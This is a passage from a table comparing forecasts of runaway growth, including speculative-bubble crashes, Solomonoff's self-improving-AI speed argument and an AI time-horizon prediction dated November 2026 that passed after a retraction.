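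| Share prices in a bubble (Sornette's group) | Traders copy one another | Dozens of bubbles | Different for each bubble | Some crashed, others ended quietly | Regime change, with a crash most likely then |
| Speed of self-improving AI (Solomonoff) | Programs design faster computers | None | Four years after the loop starts | Pending, with people still in the loop | Infinity on paper, physical limits in practice |
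| AI time horizon (Valentin2026) | Progress speeds up further progress | None | 15 November 2026 | Passed without an infinite horizon, after a retraction | Regime change, with AI able to do any intellectual work |
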